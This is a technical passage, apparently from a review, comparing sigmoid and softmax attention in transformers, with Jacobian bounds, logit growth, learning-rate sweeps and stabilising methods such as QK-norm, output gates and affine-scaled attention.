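|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 7.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4,096 | about 170 | 1 |

Each sigmoid weight is below 1, but a row of 8,192 weights can sum to nearly 8,192. A softmax output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so its norm can't exceed the largest norm among them. A sigmoid output can have a norm thousands of times larger than that if many logits are large and positive.

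### Derivatives with respect to the logits

The limit of 1/4 is correct, but softmax's own limit of 1/2 is only twice as large.

Mudarisov and colleagues measured softmax's sensitivity by slightly changing the logits in all 144 heads of GPT-2 and recording the largest resulting change in the attention weights. At temperatures below 0.1, the sensitivity was inversely proportional to the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes every logit ten times larger, made attention about ten times more sensitive.

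A diagonal Jacobian also removes a useful cancellation. Adding the same small amount h to every logit in a row leaves softmax weights unchanged, but it raises the sum of sigmoid weights by h times the sum of a(1 − a), where a is each weight. For 8,192 tokens with logits of zero, that increase is 2,048h without a bias and about h with b = −ln n. By Emadi's measure, which allows each logit to change by up to h, the total change in softmax weights is never more than h. The bias therefore makes sigmoid attention about as sensitive as softmax at the start of training, but nothing prevents its sensitivity from rising if many logits drift towards 9, where they offset the bias.

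### Key length in the query gradient

In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own logit. The weights are still coupled through the logits, because changing a query changes all the logits in its row and every token shares the same query and key matrices.

Ramapuram and colleagues set out the backward pass for both kinds of attention, and the two differ only in how they compute the gradient for the logits. Both then multiply that gradient by the keys. If uⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight aⱼ, the sigmoid gradient for one query is

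∂L/∂q = (1/√dₕ) Σⱼ aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) uⱼ kⱼ

The key kⱼ appears here as it does in the softmax gradient. If each key has 64 entries, a key with norm 8 and weight 1/2 contributes up to 0.25uⱼ. A key with a norm 1,000 times larger contributes up to 250uⱼ at the same weight, even though a(1 − a) is still 1/4.

The earlier example of two keys near a tie applies almost unchanged to sigmoid attention, because softmax over two keys is a sigmoid of the gap between their logits. The sensitive point in sigmoid attention is a logit of −b, about 9 for 8,192 tokens, rather than a tie. As key norms grow, fewer queries fall near that point, but the gradients are larger for those that do.

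### Bounds on the whole attention step

Ramapuram and colleagues' bound on the Jacobian of a sigmoid attention head, with respect to the token vectors, is

‖W_V‖ (s + 2s′ ‖W_QᵀW_K‖ × mean of ‖xᵢ‖²)

where s is n times the largest attention weight and s′ is n times the largest derivative a(1 − a). The formula leaves out the division by √dₕ. It contains the size of the query-key product, which is what grows in failing runs. If that product becomes 1,000 times larger and s′ stays the same, so does the second part of the bound.

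With b = −ln n, both s and s′ are at most exp(μ) if no logit exceeds μ in absolute value. Ramapuram and colleagues describe their bound as growing with the square of the input size, and contrast it with the exponential worst case for softmax. But μ can also grow with the square of the input size, so their bound has an exponential factor too, until s reaches n and s′ reaches n/4.

The table below compares this bound with the smaller of Castin and colleagues' two softmax bounds for 8,192 tokens of equal length, including the division by √dₕ. The bounds are in multiples of ‖W_V‖, and M is the ceiling on the logits.

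| M | Softmax | Sigmoid, b = −ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 6,300 | 90,000 |
| 100 | 31,000 | 420,000 |

According to the published theory, sigmoid attention is better while the logits are small, and softmax is better once they are large. But Ramapuram and colleagues note that their bound may be loose, since a(1 − a) becomes exponentially small when a logit is far from the sensitive point. They computed exact Jacobian norms at different sequence lengths and found that they were lower for sigmoid attention with b = −ln n than for softmax.

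Sadashivaiah and colleagues restate the theorem with a single constant that they say doesn't depend on sequence length or logit size, which can't be true in general. Suppose all 8,192 tokens in a sequence are identical and every logit is 20, so every weight is almost exactly 1. Moving all the tokens together by a small step changes each output by 8,192 times the change in one value. With 100 tokens, the factor would be 100. Under softmax, it would be 1 in both cases.

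### Does competition make logits grow?

Sigmoid attention might weaken the pressure that makes logits grow, because it removes competition between tokens. This is a better argument for it than the limit of 1/4, and it applies even if large logits are dangerous under both sigmoid and softmax.

*QUEST* points out that under softmax, a longer key draws attention away from the other keys. To keep 99% of the attention against one other token, a token needs a logit 4.6 higher, so if the other token's logit rises from 10 to 100, its own must rise from 14.6 to 104.6. Under sigmoid attention with b = −ln n, a token has a weight of 0.99 once its logit reaches 13.6, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

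Softmax also makes it hard for a head to do nothing. Its weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add has to put its attention on a token whose value is close to zero, often the first one in the sequence. In a sequence of 8,192 tokens, ignoring the other 8,191 takes a large logit. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) links the strength of such a sink to the spectral norm of the query-key product and notes that methods like σReparam restrain that norm. A sigmoid head can bring its output close to zero by lowering its logits. With a bias of −log n, where n is the sequence length, logits of −5 make all 8,192 weights sum to less than 0.01.

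The Merck stress test fits this argument, because the logits stayed small in the sigmoid run. But the test did not separate the effect of competition from that of the limit on each weight. The argument also explains moderate logits better than extreme ones. A single sink token can saturate softmax with a logit far below the thousands, and competition between tokens could push logits that high only if the lower logits kept closing the gap.

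### Logit growth with squared ReLU

The squared-ReLU experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, in which the logits still grew, bears directly on the role of competition. Their replacement for softmax computes each weight from one logit:

aᵢⱼ = max(zᵢⱼ, 0)² / √n

Like sigmoid attention, this function has a diagonal Jacobian and no competition between tokens, so logit growth requires neither softmax nor competition.

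The experiment does not test sigmoid attention, though, because neither the squared ReLU nor its derivative has an upper limit. With 512 tokens, the two functions behave very differently at large logits:

| Logit | Squared-ReLU weight | Its derivative | Sigmoid weight | Its derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 440 | 8.8 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 44,000 | 88 | 1 | almost 0 |

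Doubling the query and key matrices makes a positive squared-ReLU weight 16 times larger. Large attention outputs could therefore make a squared-ReLU model unstable, whereas a sigmoid limits the norm of each output to n times that of the longest value vector. The remaining possibility is that sigmoid attention prevents logit growth because its weights level off. Repeating the same sweep with sigmoid attention and recording the max logits would test this.

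### Learning-rate sweeps with sigmoid attention

Ramapuram and colleagues came close to running that test. They used Wortsman and colleagues' measure of learning-rate sensitivity and the same seven peak learning rates. Their language models had 2.2 million to 440 million non-embedding weights and trained on 512-token sequences for about 16,000 steps with b = −ln n.

Without QK-norm, both sigmoid and softmax models were sensitive to the learning rate. QK-norm made both considerably more stable. The sweep covers several model sizes and learning rates, so it is better evidence on ordinary language models than the Merck comparison. It suggests that sigmoid attention does not replace QK-norm at high learning rates. However, it compares final losses, so it does not establish that growing logits caused the sigmoid models to fail.

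### Large outputs at the start of training

The instability that Ramapuram and colleagues emphasise is caused instead by the size of the attention output early in training. They first saw it in a single-layer language model trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. Sigmoid attention without a bias learned less well than softmax with either of two common position encodings.

Two changes closed the gap. One was a negative bias that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The other was ALiBi, a position encoding that subtracts more from a logit the further apart its two tokens are, and so brings most of the weights close to zero. Dividing the weights by the sequence length or its square root, as earlier work had proposed, worked slightly less well than the bias.

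Image models were easier to train. A vision transformer with sigmoid attention needed neither a bias nor QK-norm, although its accuracy fell by one percentage point without LayerScale, the learned factor on each block's output. Sequence length probably explains part of the difference. A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so without a bias the initial attention weights sum to about 98, compared with 2,048 for 4,096 tokens of text.

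Sigmoid attention was harder to stabilize in speech recognition. The softmax baselines trained without QK-norm, but sigmoid models without it had large spikes in the loss and gradient norm. With QK-norm and b = −ln n, the loss was smooth and only two to five small gradient spikes remained. A learned bias starting at −10 removed those as well. In a 255-million-parameter model, sigmoid attention then got 2.4% of words wrong on clean speech and 5.5% on harder recordings, compared with 2.3% and 5.7% for softmax.

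In larger language models, the bias was enough for sequences of 2,048 tokens but not for 4,096. The extra normalisation, called hybrid-norm, acts on the attention output before the model adds it to the skip connection. The scores below are averages over a set of English tests.

| Weights | Tokens | Hybrid-norm | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | No | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | No | 49.2% | 48.2% |
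| 1 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 59.0% | 59.6% |

Ramapuram and colleagues attribute the drop in the second row to slight instabilities. Hybrid-norm restores the limit on output size that sigmoid attention loses by dropping the shared sum. With hybrid-norm, sigmoid attention works at least as well as softmax at these sizes, but the improvement of less than one percentage point is too small to justify switching.

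The Merck group's models gained somewhat more. In the runs with gradient clipping, the sigmoid model's validation loss with 4,096 tokens was 0.011 to 0.035 lower than the softmax model's on all six test datasets. With 2,048 tokens, it was lower on five of the six, and softmax was better by 0.002 on the heart dataset. Training the sigmoid model also took 4% fewer GPU hours with 4,096 tokens and 9% fewer with 2,048. These gains may be specific to gene data, where competition between tokens makes less sense than in text.

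### Gates on the output of attention

Some recent models use a sigmoid elsewhere in the attention layer. An output gate keeps softmax and multiplies its result by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector x:

gated output = attention output ⊙ sigmoid(xW)

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* notes that such a gate leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The gate therefore does not limit the logits, but it does give a head an easy way to do nothing.

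Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants for Alibaba's Qwen models. Gates on the attention output worked best. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, they lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, while gates on the keys lowered it only to 6.02 and gates on the queries only to 5.98.

They then tested stability in a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion weights. They narrowed the gated model's feed-forward layers to keep the number of weights equal. The table gives perplexities.

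| Training tokens | Batch size | Peak learning rate | Standard | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 1,024 | 0.004 | 7.42 | 7.29 |
| 400 billion | 1,024 | 0.008 | 9.20 | 7.33 |
| 1 trillion | 4,096 | 0.0053 | 7.36 | 7.10 |
| 1 trillion | 4,096 | 0.008 | Diverged | 7.08 |

The gate let this model train at a higher learning rate. A 28-layer model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens also had far fewer loss spikes with the gate. But normalising the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, instead of using the gate, also stabilised the 400-billion-token run at the higher rate, with a perplexity of 7.41.

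Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate works by reducing very large activations, which cause rounding errors in BF16. In the 15-billion-parameter model, adding the gate reduced the largest activation in a layer, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94, and the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. When the gate was restricted to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could not shut a head off, these figures were 892 and 45.1%.

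This supports the idea that softmax heads use sinks because they have no other way to do nothing. It is only indirect evidence about logit growth, because activations are not logits and attention can concentrate on one token even when the logits are fairly small. Large activations and attention sinks also don't always shrink together. A gate on the values reduced the largest activations to 125 but left 29.7% of the attention on the first token.

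### Affine-scaled attention

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, change the weights themselves, but only after softmax has produced them:

new weight = α × softmax weight + (ᾱ − α) / N

The scale α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token, ᾱ is a running average of α, and N is the number of keys. For a query that can attend to all N tokens, the new weights sum to ᾱ whatever α is, although Bae and colleagues present the method as a way to free attention weights from having to sum to 1. Lowering α mainly takes weight from the favoured tokens and spreads it evenly over all N tokens, which helps explain why attention entropy was higher in most layers.

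The method does not cap the logits either. It multiplies the softmax Jacobian by α, which can shrink but not enlarge the gradient that reaches the queries and keys. As with an ordinary softmax, that gradient depends on the lengths of the keys.

The trials used models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens to imitate larger models. Average accuracy on six tests rose by 0.7, 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Bae and colleagues report lower and smoother gradient norms for the two smaller models. The standard models also trained without diverging, so the trials do not show whether replacing softmax prevents divergence.

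Bae and colleagues also found that the mean query-key product fell steadily during training in their 3-billion-parameter model with standard attention. They suggest that the model was learning to weaken competition between tokens. But logits could still explode in a few heads while the mean falls, because those heads contribute little to an average over the whole model. The mean would also fall if all the logits in each row dropped by the same amount, which would not change the softmax output.

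Affine scaling and output gates can work together because they act at different points. Adding affine scaling to gated models raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 58.0% at 1 billion parameters and from 61.6% to 63.1% at 3 billion.
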